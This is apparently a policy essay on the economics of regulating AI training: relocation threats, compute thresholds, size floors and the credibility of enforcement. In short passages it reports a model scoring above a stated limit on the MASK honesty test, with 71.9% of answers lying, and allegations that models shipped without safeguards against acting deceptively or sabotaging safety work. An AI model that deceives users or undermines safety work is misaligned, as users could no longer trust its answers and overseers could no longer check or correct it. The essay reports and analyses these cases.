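China has some of the same powers. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with its export and investment laws, even though Manus was small and had already moved.

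### Regulation, evasion and wider regulation

The dispute over chips follows a pattern that Lancieri et al. (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe for AI law in general. They study what happens when governments compete to lead in AI and companies respond strategically.

Regulation can be modelled as a game in stages between governments and companies. A government regulates, and companies respond by moving the regulated activity somewhere more lenient or by lobbying to shape the rules. The government then extends its law to cover what they do abroad. If every government does this, companies face many overlapping duties, which Lancieri calls fragmentation. Governments with similar interests may therefore agree on common rules and form a club. Rivalry between countries makes such agreements harder to reach and pushes countries towards isolation.

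The earlier example of a law that costs €50 million a year to obey shows why both problems matter. The company gained by training abroad only while the law was limited to domestic training. Suppose ten countries pass laws covering every model sold there, each with its own tests and paperwork. The company would pay €500 million a year to sell in all ten, and it would leave any market that earned it less than €50 million a year. If the ten countries accepted one set of tests and documents, the total could fall back towards €50 million.

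Companies can also anticipate changes in the law. If a foreign site costs €60 million to build and saves €30 million a year, the company needs two years to recover its money, so it will stay at home if it expects the government to widen the law before then. Renting pays off much sooner because the company commits so little. Alibaba and ByteDance had about 19 months between the ban on H20 exports and the remote-access rule, long enough for several training runs.

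The MATCH Act, one of the chip measures in the defence bill, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. It belongs to the club stage, except that the United States would pressure countries to join.

### The case that havens will compete for AI companies

Nussbaum (2023) is much more pessimistic. In *Offshore*, written for the law and national security publication Lawfare, he argues that small states will use lax rules to attract AI companies, as they have done with banks and shell companies. He imagines a firm that wants to generate propaganda for a foreign election. It has a holding company in Bermuda, licenses a model from Ireland, buys data from a country with weak privacy law, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends its profits to Guernsey, so no single authority sees the whole operation.

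He also points out that shipowners register a large share of the world's ships in Panama and Liberia to avoid stricter rules on safety, tax and working conditions. If they can do this with huge objects that anyone can track, he reasons, it should be easier with software. American states compete similarly, such as Delaware for company registrations and South Dakota for trusts.

The comparison is weaker for frontier training. A ship's owner can change its flag by filing papers, and a tax haven needs little more than lawyers and a registry. A haven for large training runs would need a great deal of electricity and thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers, all of which are exposed to American pressure. Malaysia had both the power and the chips, and the United States still imposed conditions on its data centres. Countries also have a partial remedy when activity moves abroad. Ports can inspect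 and detain a foreign ship whatever flag it flies, and the EU can similarly apply its AI rules to a foreign model sold in Europe.

Nussbaum's argument applies better to smaller models and harmful uses, which were his main concern. He expected models to become cheaper and spread to organisations with less to lose, and that has happened. The propaganda firm he describes could now run a downloaded model on a few rented chips in almost any country. He thinks governments would have to recruit large technology companies to detect abuse, as they recruited banks to fight money laundering, and he doubts this would work very well.

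### Threats to leave and what companies did

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It announced an office in Dublin that September, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Lawmakers changed the Act considerably in the meantime, so Altman's condition may never have been met. He had also threatened only to leave the European market, which would not have required OpenAI to move any training.

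In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that leaving would not help, because the bill covered any company that did business in California. The governor vetoed it, so nobody knows what companies would have done. California passed SB 53 a year later, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. That is only weak evidence against the earlier warnings, because SB 53 is milder than SB 1047.

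Companies have been readier to delay products in Europe.

| Product | First general release | Release in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 3 months |

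These delays had little to do with rules on training compute. Google and Meta had to answer questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, and Apple blamed EU competition law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. All five products eventually reached Europe, although some lacked features at first. Meta also withheld rights to some of its open-weight models from Europeans. None of the five companies is known to have moved its training because of these disputes.

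This pattern makes sense given the costs. Delaying a product costs a company a few months of revenue in one market, and it can reverse the decision at any time. A company can threaten to leave without spending anything, and the threat may win concessions, which is presumably why companies threaten to move much more often than they do it.

### How often other industries move

Pollution rules offer the longest record of companies facing stricter law in one place than in another. Rema Hanna studied American multinationals after the Clean Air Act imposed strict controls on counties with dirty air. The affected companies increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found that when an American industry's pollution-control costs rose by 1%, its net imports rose by 0.2% from Mexico and 0.4% from Canada. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues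 studied more than 1,000 multinationals under the EU's carbon trading scheme and found no evidence that they had shifted emissions out of Europe. However, the companies received many of their permits free, which reduced the pressure to move.

Effects within a country can be larger. Michael Greenstone estimated that American counties under the strict air rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years, compared with counties under looser ones. Some of those jobs will have reappeared elsewhere in the United States, so the national loss was smaller. American states that regulate AI should expect more movement than the federal government would, at least if their laws apply only to activity inside the state.

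Multinationals can move profits abroad more easily than they can move operations. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. They could do this largely through contracts and internal prices, without moving factories or many workers.

People respond less, except for foreigners. Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva studied where the most successful inventors chose to live. If a country raised its top tax rate from 40% to 46%, inventors would keep 10% less of each additional dollar. They estimate that the country would then lose about 0.3% of its domestic top inventors and about 10% of its foreign ones.

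Training computation is probably easier to move than the average factory, and a rented training run is easier to move than any plant. Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier found that pollution costs affected trade more in industries whose plants were easy to relocate, so a 5% shift in foreign assets may be too low an estimate for computation, though not necessarily for whole companies. AI researchers are harder to predict, but many of those working in the United States come from other countries, so they may respond more like the foreign inventors than the native ones.

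## How a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold covers a different set of models each year, so a developer can come under a training law, or drop out of it, without relocating. Frontier companies keep spending more on training, so more models pass the threshold, including some from developers the lawmakers did not intend to cover. Training methods also improve, so a model as dangerous as the ones that prompted the law can later require less compute than the threshold.

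### What has happened to 10²⁵ FLOP

EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. A list kept by Epoch AI includes four models from that year at or above that threshold: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection. By mid-2025, when the list ends, the total was 33.

| Date | Models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute needed to match a 10²⁵ model of 2023 |
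|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 10²⁵ |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| End of 2026 | About 60, if the 2024–25 pace continued | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| End of 2028 | 103 to 306 (forecast) | 4.1 × 10²² |

The right-hand column assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the rate given earlier. The forecast comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Developers added 29 models in the 18 months to mid-2025. At that pace the total would reach about 100 by the end of 2028, so growth would not have to speed up to reach the bottom of the forecast range.

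The number of developers has grown much more slowly than the number of models. Only 12 organisations made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. But the 12 include the oil company Saudi Aramco, and lawmakers who were worried about frontier AI probably did not have it in mind.

Forecasts for the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP are harder to check. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run, assumed that the sizes of other models would follow the historical distribution below it, and counted the models above the threshold. Its median forecast was about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Even its conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, had 61 by 2030.

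The forecast assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so growth at that rate would bring the largest run to about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about a seventh of that. This is only weak evidence that growth has been slower than forecast, because the figure is a round number from a political dispute and companies seldom publish how much compute they actually used.

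Models below the threshold have meanwhile caught up with older ones above it. Seven months after the release of OpenAI's o1, which is on Epoch AI's list, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B nearly matched o1's score on a science exam. EXAONE took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold.

A science exam does not measure danger, but Claude Opus 4 is a more worrying example. When Anthropic released it in May 2025, the company added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the time until a model of equal ability needs less than a threshold *T* is:

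years = ln(1.5 × 10²⁶ ÷ T) ÷ ln 3

That gives about four months for 10²⁶ and two and a half years for 10²⁵. On these figures, by the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a developer could have matched Claude Opus 4 without reaching California's threshold, and from late 2027 could do so without reaching the EU's.

### The case for counting compute anyway

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Larger training runs reliably reduce a model's prediction errors, which usually makes it more capable and therefore riskier. Like lawmakers, Heim and Koessler value compute because developers can calculate it in advance and it tracks cost. They add that a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. A developer who trains with less compute to avoid the law will generally get a weaker,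 less risky model.

In their view, a company that crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model. The safeguards required should then depend on the test results. A law could require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

Heim and Koessler accept that the threshold will need updating, but say it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include evidence that models of a given size are harmless and cheaper computing, which puts smaller developers above the threshold. The right threshold also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand their attempts.

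Outsiders cannot always check a model's total training compute, so a regulator would need access to the developer's records. A cloud company can check its customers, but Google, Meta and xAI train in their own data centres. Epoch AI had to infer the compute of several models from their test scores, and when it tried this method on models with known totals, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave no figure for eight of the 33 models on its list, and could not tell whether another 22 belonged there.

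Heim and Koessler's advice that laws should count only pretraining, the main run on a large mass of text, is out of date. They gave it because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total compute. By July 2025, xAI was saying that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had taken about as much compute as pretraining. The laws and bills that count both, including SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, better reflect this change.

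### Why developers keep needing less

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, set out the opposing case in 2024 in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He compares AI laws with the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law, which puts stricter rules on larger banks. Banks generally want to grow, so most will put up with the rules. Developers, by contrast, would try to use less compute even if no law existed, because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

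According to Ball, start-ups, universities and Chinese companies have to economise on compute because they cannot get enough chips, and the largest companies do so because even a tiny saving is worth millions of dollars. Many of the improvements are public, and the rest spread as employees change jobs. His example is a free model from the company Cohere that beat the original GPT-4 about a year after GPT-4's release, with one eighteenth as many parameters by his count.

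Ball concludes that a government has two bad options. If it raises the threshold to keep up with the largest runs, the law covers only a few rich companies, which already test their models extensively, while others soon reach the same ability with less compute. If it leaves the threshold alone, the law eventually covers much of the industry. He would stop using compute thresholds to trigger regulation of models, except perhaps for reporting at the frontier, and rely on existing law and technical standards for testing.

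His argument explains the spread of capable models below the threshold better than it explains what the leading companies have done. Those companies have become more efficient but used the savings for larger training runs, so their total compute has kept rising. A compute threshold can therefore still identify the leading companies, but it is much worse at identifying companies that reach the same ability a year or two later.

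Models also gain some of their ability from computing that isn't counted in their training totals. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* names two sources, inference scaling and distillation.

Inference scaling means giving a model more compute when it answers. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 40 times as much compute per answer as one that writes 500, and none of that compute counts as training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which use inference scaling, probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

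In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At two operations per parameter per token, producing 100 billion tokens of answers with it takes:

2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10¹¹ ≈ 8.1 × 10²² FLOP

That is 0.2% of the original training compute. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, so the smaller model's total would include this amount but not the compute that trained Llama. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, took another approach. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the compute cost more than $5 million, which excluded anyone distilling a model cheaply at home.

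### The objection to Anthropic's draft bill

The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP reached Washington in October 2026, when a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices leaked to the press. Safety advocates thought the bill was too weak, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of it.

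David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, made the opposite objection to it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of his post of 17 October, headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes, he argued that compliance would cost small firms and independent developers relatively more than rich laboratories, which would help the laboratories compete.

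Sacks is right that start-ups can cross this threshold, as Inflection did in 2023. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP now costs about $19 million, and it will cost less than $7 million by the end of 2030 if computing gets 30% cheaper each year. His point about independent developers is much weaker if it includes hobbyists, because one RTX 5090 would take 3,800 years to complete such a run.

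Whether start-ups would have duties depends on the bill's other conditions. Anthropic's June 2026 framework combined the 10²⁵ threshold with a size test. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. A bill that kept this test would leave out nearly every start-up, however much compute $19 million could buy. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", meaning $500 million in revenue. WIRED wrote that a handful might, given how much money frontier development now takes.

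Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered critics of the draft in a post quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He promised clearer wording on state powers and said that the draft took its "risk threshold" from Californian law. California's compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, so he must have meant the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, which does not address Sacks's criticism.

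Sacks had also criticised Anthropic's proposals in August. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but the rules in a thriving industry can still favour its largest companies, a problem that a size test addresses more directly.

### Ways of updating the threshold

| Remedy | Keeps small developers out | Covers dangerous models below the old line | Could cover a hobbyist |
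|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a revenue or spending floor | Yes | No | No |
| Raising the number | Yes | No | No |
| Lowering the number | No | Yes | Yes, eventually |
| Testing capabilities | Only if their models pass | Yes | Yes |
| Regulating companies by size | Yes | Only those of large companies | No |

A floor set in dollars goes out of date far more slowly than a compute threshold. With inflation at 3% a year, $500 million loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. If training efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall almost 60,000-fold over the same period. Legislators can also adjust the floor to win votes. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that the author of SB 53 had raised the bill's floor from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns.

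Revenue alone is a poor test, because a company can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised money on that scale without a product. The July text of the FRONTIER Act closed the loophole by dropping the revenue test for its basic duties.

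The same U.S. House text lets an Under Secretary of Commerce change the thresholds by rule, but only upwards. The official must review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or not. A new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. The official must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. But if those advances made smaller models dangerous, the official couldn't lower the thresholds to cover them. The revision the sponsors announced in November may change this wording.

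Other laws treat the question differently:

- **EU:** The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure in either direction by a delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block.
- **California:** The legislature struck out the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer. The state's Department of Technology must instead recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and lawmakers would have to pass them.
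- **A Senate bill from 2025:** Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal under which the Energy Secretary could suggest a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

The Dodd-Frank Act shows why a power to raise a threshold needs a power to lower it. Congress first required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets, then raised the general threshold to $250 billion in 2018 because the law covered too many ordinary banks. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold, when it collapsed in 2023 and the government protected all its depositors.

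Capability tests measure what lawmakers care about, but they can be run only once a model exists, so they work better after a compute filter than in place of one. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would combine test results with compute, cost, revenue and research spending, and exempt start-ups. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists further measures, such as the number of users. A draft statute by Ball sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. A user count is easy to check, but it misses models that a company uses only internally.

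The fullest argument for regulating the company is a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) that Ball co-wrote. Under its proposal, the duties would start once a developer's yearly spending on AI research or compute reached a set amount, and many of them would cover how the developer works. A company's total budget includes its experiments, distillation and reinforcement learning, so this avoids much of the trouble with counting compute for each training run. However, it could miss a capable company that spends little. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its v3 model at $5.6 million, although that figure excluded earlier research and the cost of buying chips.

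Setting a floor, raising the threshold or basing the rules on companies would each keep hobbyists out of scope. Lowering the threshold to keep pace with efficiency gains could eventually bring them in. A threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 and fell threefold a year would now be 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If gaming cards keep improving at 28% a year, a single top card could cross the threshold with a year of training by about 2030.

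A capability test with no size condition could cover hobbyists immediately. A person can fine-tune a published model in an evening, and if the result met the test's definition of dangerous, the law would apply however little compute it took. But hobbyists would then have to test their own models, or someone else would have to be paid to test the more than two million models on Hugging Face. An exemption for non-commercial models would remove that burden, but it would also let someone give away a dangerous model.

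## What uneven enforcement does to compliance and credibility

Critics of AI training laws sometimes argue that a law which cannot bind everyone weakens itself. On this view, if hobbyists and some foreign developers can ignore the law, it burdens only those who choose to obey, and in time they stop taking it seriously too. The argument contains four predictions, which researchers have tested separately in other areas of law:

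- Companies that comply bear costs that their competitors escape.
- Developers stay just below the size at which the law's duties begin.
- Officials enforce the law mainly against visible targets.
- People who see others ignore a law lose respect for the law in general.

### Costs that competitors escape

A company that spends money on compliance must charge more or earn less than a competitor that doesn't. How much business it loses depends on the size of the cost and on how easily customers can switch. American sales tax offers a clean test. For years Amazon did not collect the tax in many states, while local shops had to, which gave Amazon a price advantage of around 7%. Brian Baugh, Itzhak Ben-David and Hoonsuk Park examined households' transactions after several states made Amazon collect the tax, and found that their spending at Amazon fell by 9.4%.

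The paperwork required by state AI laws probably costs much less than that relative to sales. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. If a developer spent $10 million a year complying with California's SB 53, that would be 2% of revenue if it were just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.05% if it had $20 billion. Few customers would switch to a competitor over that expense, and a foreign competitor with paying customers in California probably has the same duties.

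Holding back a new model is far more expensive, because customers can move to a competitor in the meantime. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, according to Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The promise was voluntary, so the case does not establish that companies would break a law, but it supports the prediction that an expensive duty is hard to sustain when competitors are exempt.

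The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers both small and large companies, but the small ones seem to have suffered more. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies in 61 countries and estimated that exposure to the GDPR cut profits by 8% on average. Small technology companies lost more, while the largest were hardly affected. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave, while launches of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have depended on misusing people's data, and in those cases the law worked as intended.

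Compliance with consent rules was also patchy. Midas Nouwens and colleagues checked the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. Most AI training laws exempt small developers to spare them the cost of compliance, but this gives companies a reason to stay small.

### Staying just under the line

French labour law has a sharp line of this kind. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and send the government monthly details of its employment contracts. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that far fewer manufacturers had 50 employees than 49.

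In their model, a firm is indifferent between stopping at 49 workers and growing to *n* workers when:

α f(49) − 49w = α f(n) − τwn − F

Here α is the manager's ability, f(n) is the output that *n* workers produce and *w* is the wage. Above the threshold, the law multiplies the cost of every worker by τ and adds a fixed cost F. For a manager with slightly less ability than this, the gain from growing would not cover those costs, so the firm stops at 49 workers.

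Garicano and colleagues estimated τ at 1.023 from the shape of the firm size distribution, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Under their baseline assumptions, that tax makes a firm above the size threshold want about 11% fewer workers at a given wage. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Small firms gained because they paid lower wages and were exempt from the duties, while workers and large firms lost.

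The jump at 50 employees is less clear in payroll records than in tax records. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later concluded that much of the jump came from firms underreporting their employees. False reporting is at least as plausible for training compute, which outsiders usually cannot measure.

An AI developer has a similar choice at 10²⁶ FLOP, where a run costs about $190 million at the rental price used earlier. Suppose every doubling of compute adds the same amount to a model's value. Let *S* be what the developer would ideally spend on the run, and *r* its ideal compute divided by the threshold. Cutting the run back to the threshold then costs the developer:

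S × (ln r − 1 + 1/r)

For an ideal run 20% above the threshold, *S* is $228 million and the loss is $3.6 million. If compliance cost $5 million, the developer would do better to stay below the threshold. Once the ideal run is more than about 24% above the threshold, crossing is worth the money. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would pass through that range in seven weeks. Even a $50 million compliance cost would hold it back for less than five months. Staying below the threshold therefore suits a slow-growing company much better than a leading one. The largest size class also has only about a dozen organisations, too few to reveal bunching as French firms did.

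Companies may also aim for limits they set themselves. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 safety framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. One score cannot prove that xAI was aiming for the limit, but it had an incentive to do so. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

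### Enforcement against visible targets

An authority with few staff gets the most cases by pursuing offenders who are easy to find, but they may not be the most harmful. In 2010 American police made about 784,000 arrests for possessing cannabis, while about 29 million people used it. The American Civil Liberties Union calculated that Black people were 3.7 times as likely as white people to be arrested for possession, although the two groups used cannabis at similar rates. Who was arrested depended more on where police chose to patrol and whom they chose to search than on who broke the law.

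AI regulators also have to choose whom to pursue. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the EU's model evaluation unit at 36. After its first general requests, the AI Office concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents' break-ins had made headlines. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images made by its chatbot Grok, which regulators around the world were already investigating.

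These choices are easier to defend than the pattern of cannabis arrests, because the companies are large and the incidents were serious. A less obvious bias comes from how much each company publishes. The Midas Project finds alleged breaches by comparing a company's written promises with its published test results, so a company that promises little is hard to catch.

If regulators punish only broken promises, careful companies have a reason to promise less. Anthropic may have responded to this incentive. Gallagher writes that shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate document to satisfy the law, and that this document was much thinner than its voluntary policy. It defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

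### Whether ignored laws lose respect

The psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) reports the best-known research on legal compliance. Interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents, and 804 of them again a year later, to ask how often they broke six everyday laws, including those on speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who thought the authorities deserved obedience reported fewer offences, even after Tyler controlled for how likely they thought they were to be punished.

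Tyler argued that people see authorities as legitimate when officials treat them fairly, but his data were self-reports, and later work casts doubt on whether officials can use this effect. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in 2017 and found little evidence that fairer treatment causes people to break fewer laws. In a Queensland trial, police at randomly chosen roadside breath tests followed a script designed to be fair and respectful, and drivers thought better of them afterwards. When Scottish police tried something similar, drivers' trust in them fell.

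Two other experiments come closer to the critics' claim. In the Dutch city of Groningen, Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg put up a fence with two notices. One banned locking bicycles to the fence, and the other told pedestrians not to use a gap in it. With bicycles unlocked nearby, 27% of people went through the gap. When the researchers locked the bicycles to the fence, 82% did. In the United States, Janice Nadler gave volunteers newspaper stories about laws that seemed either just or unjust. Those who read about unjust laws said they would be more willing to commit unrelated minor offences.

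Both results concern small offences, and Nadler measured only what people said they would do. A 2019 review led by Daniel O'Brien found no consistent evidence that neighbourhood disorder makes residents more aggressive, so the effect may not extend to serious crime.

Critics usually cite Prohibition, the American ban on making and selling alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated from indirect evidence, such as deaths from alcoholism and arrests for drunkenness, that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level at first, then recovered to 60–70% over the next several years. The recovery fits the claim that compliance decays when enforcement is weak. But the law was still associated with a drop in drinking of about a third, even though millions of people broke it. We don't know whether Prohibition made Americans respect other laws less, because reliable opinion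 polls did not yet exist.

This effect spreads only if people see the breach. Drinkers in the 1920s knew where the illegal bars were, and pedestrians in Groningen could see the bicycles. Nobody sees a hobbyist fine-tune a model at home, so others are unlikely to conclude from it that the law is optional. A famous company that openly breaks a rule without penalty is a much more visible example.

### Laws that work although most offenders escape

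Many useful laws go mostly unenforced. Victims in England and Wales report fewer than one in seven frauds, and nearly half of cars on British motorways exceed the speed limit when traffic flows freely, yet few people would repeal the laws against fraud or speeding.

Enforcement at a low rate can still change behaviour. Oregon's state police had never caught most speeders when budget cuts in February 2003 led the state to lay off 35% of the officers who patrolled its roads. Gregory DeAngelo and Benjamin Hansen found that the police then issued far fewer tickets, and that road injuries and deaths rose. In Becker's model, even a small expected penalty deters people who gain little from the offence.

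A law aimed at large developers can also be defended on the ground that it doesn't need to catch hobbyists. If the developers it covers create a share *s* of the total risk, and the law removes a fraction *e* of that share, it reduces the total by *s* × *e*. For example, if *s* is 90% and *e* is 30%, total risk falls by 27%. Extending the law to everyone else would add three percentage points to that reduction if it worked as well on them, and it would probably work less well.

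The defence depends on large developers creating most of the risk. Small models are less capable, but there are many more of them. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, while only 33 models had reached 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. If the makers of a typical hosted model used about 10¹⁸ FLOP of their own, the number of models grows roughly fivefold with each tenfold drop in compute. The largest models would account for most of the risk only if a model with a tenth of the compute was, on average, less than a fifth as risky. That standard is probably too strict, because many of the two million models are copies or abandoned tests.

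Whether risk falls that steeply depends on the kind of harm. It probably does for autonomous hacking. OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber risk, its highest level, which means the model can carry out advanced attacks by itself, and the home models described earlier lag well behind the frontier. The risk of child abuse images does not fall that way at all, since offenders make them with small image models and gain little from a larger one. Compute-based laws are the wrong tool for that harm, unlike the British offence described earlier.

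The defence also weakens over time, because home models catch up within about a year. If companies keep publishing weights at the same rate, a law that covers only large developers will delay but not prevent the spread of a dangerous ability. The delay may still be valuable if others use it to fix vulnerable software.

### Laws that state a norm

Some legal scholars think a law can change conduct even without a credible threat of punishment. Richard McAdams argues in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015) that people learn from a law what others expect of them and what lawmakers have concluded about a risk. They may change their behaviour because they want approval, or because they now believe the activity is dangerous.

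Patricia Funk found evidence for this in Switzerland, where some cantons had fined people about one franc for not voting. Turnout fell by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points when they abolished the fine, although hardly anyone can have feared such a small penalty. Bans on smoking in public buildings also tend to work with few prosecutions, partly because other people object to smoking there.

A weak penalty can reduce compliance. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that started fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw lateness as a service they could buy. The rate stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

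SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million could work the same way. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in 26 minutes. But employees and investors may care more about a public finding that a company broke a safety law than about the fine. SB 53 also protects staff who report violations and entitles those who win their cases to legal fees, according to the National Law Review. An engineer who objects to a release can therefore now cite a legal duty rather than only a company promise.

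For hobbyists, the expressive effect probably depends on whether their online communities accept the rule. Those communities are more likely to accept a ban on models that generate abuse images than a duty to register.

### Compliance with AI laws in 2026

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), describes SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The leading developers have published frameworks, which is the easy part, but whether they follow them is more disputed. The Midas Project has made most of the public allegations that they don't.

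| Model | The developer's own rule | Midas Project's allegation | The developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High cyber risk requires safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work | OpenAI released it without them | The rule applies only if the model can also work alone for long periods |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, June to September 2026 | Every new model gets a risk tier in each of four categories | OpenAI published no tiers | It is confident that it complies, and it tested the models under another framework |
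| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | A material gain in performance requires new evaluations | Google pointed to tests of an earlier model | It ran further tests, which found the model safe to launch |

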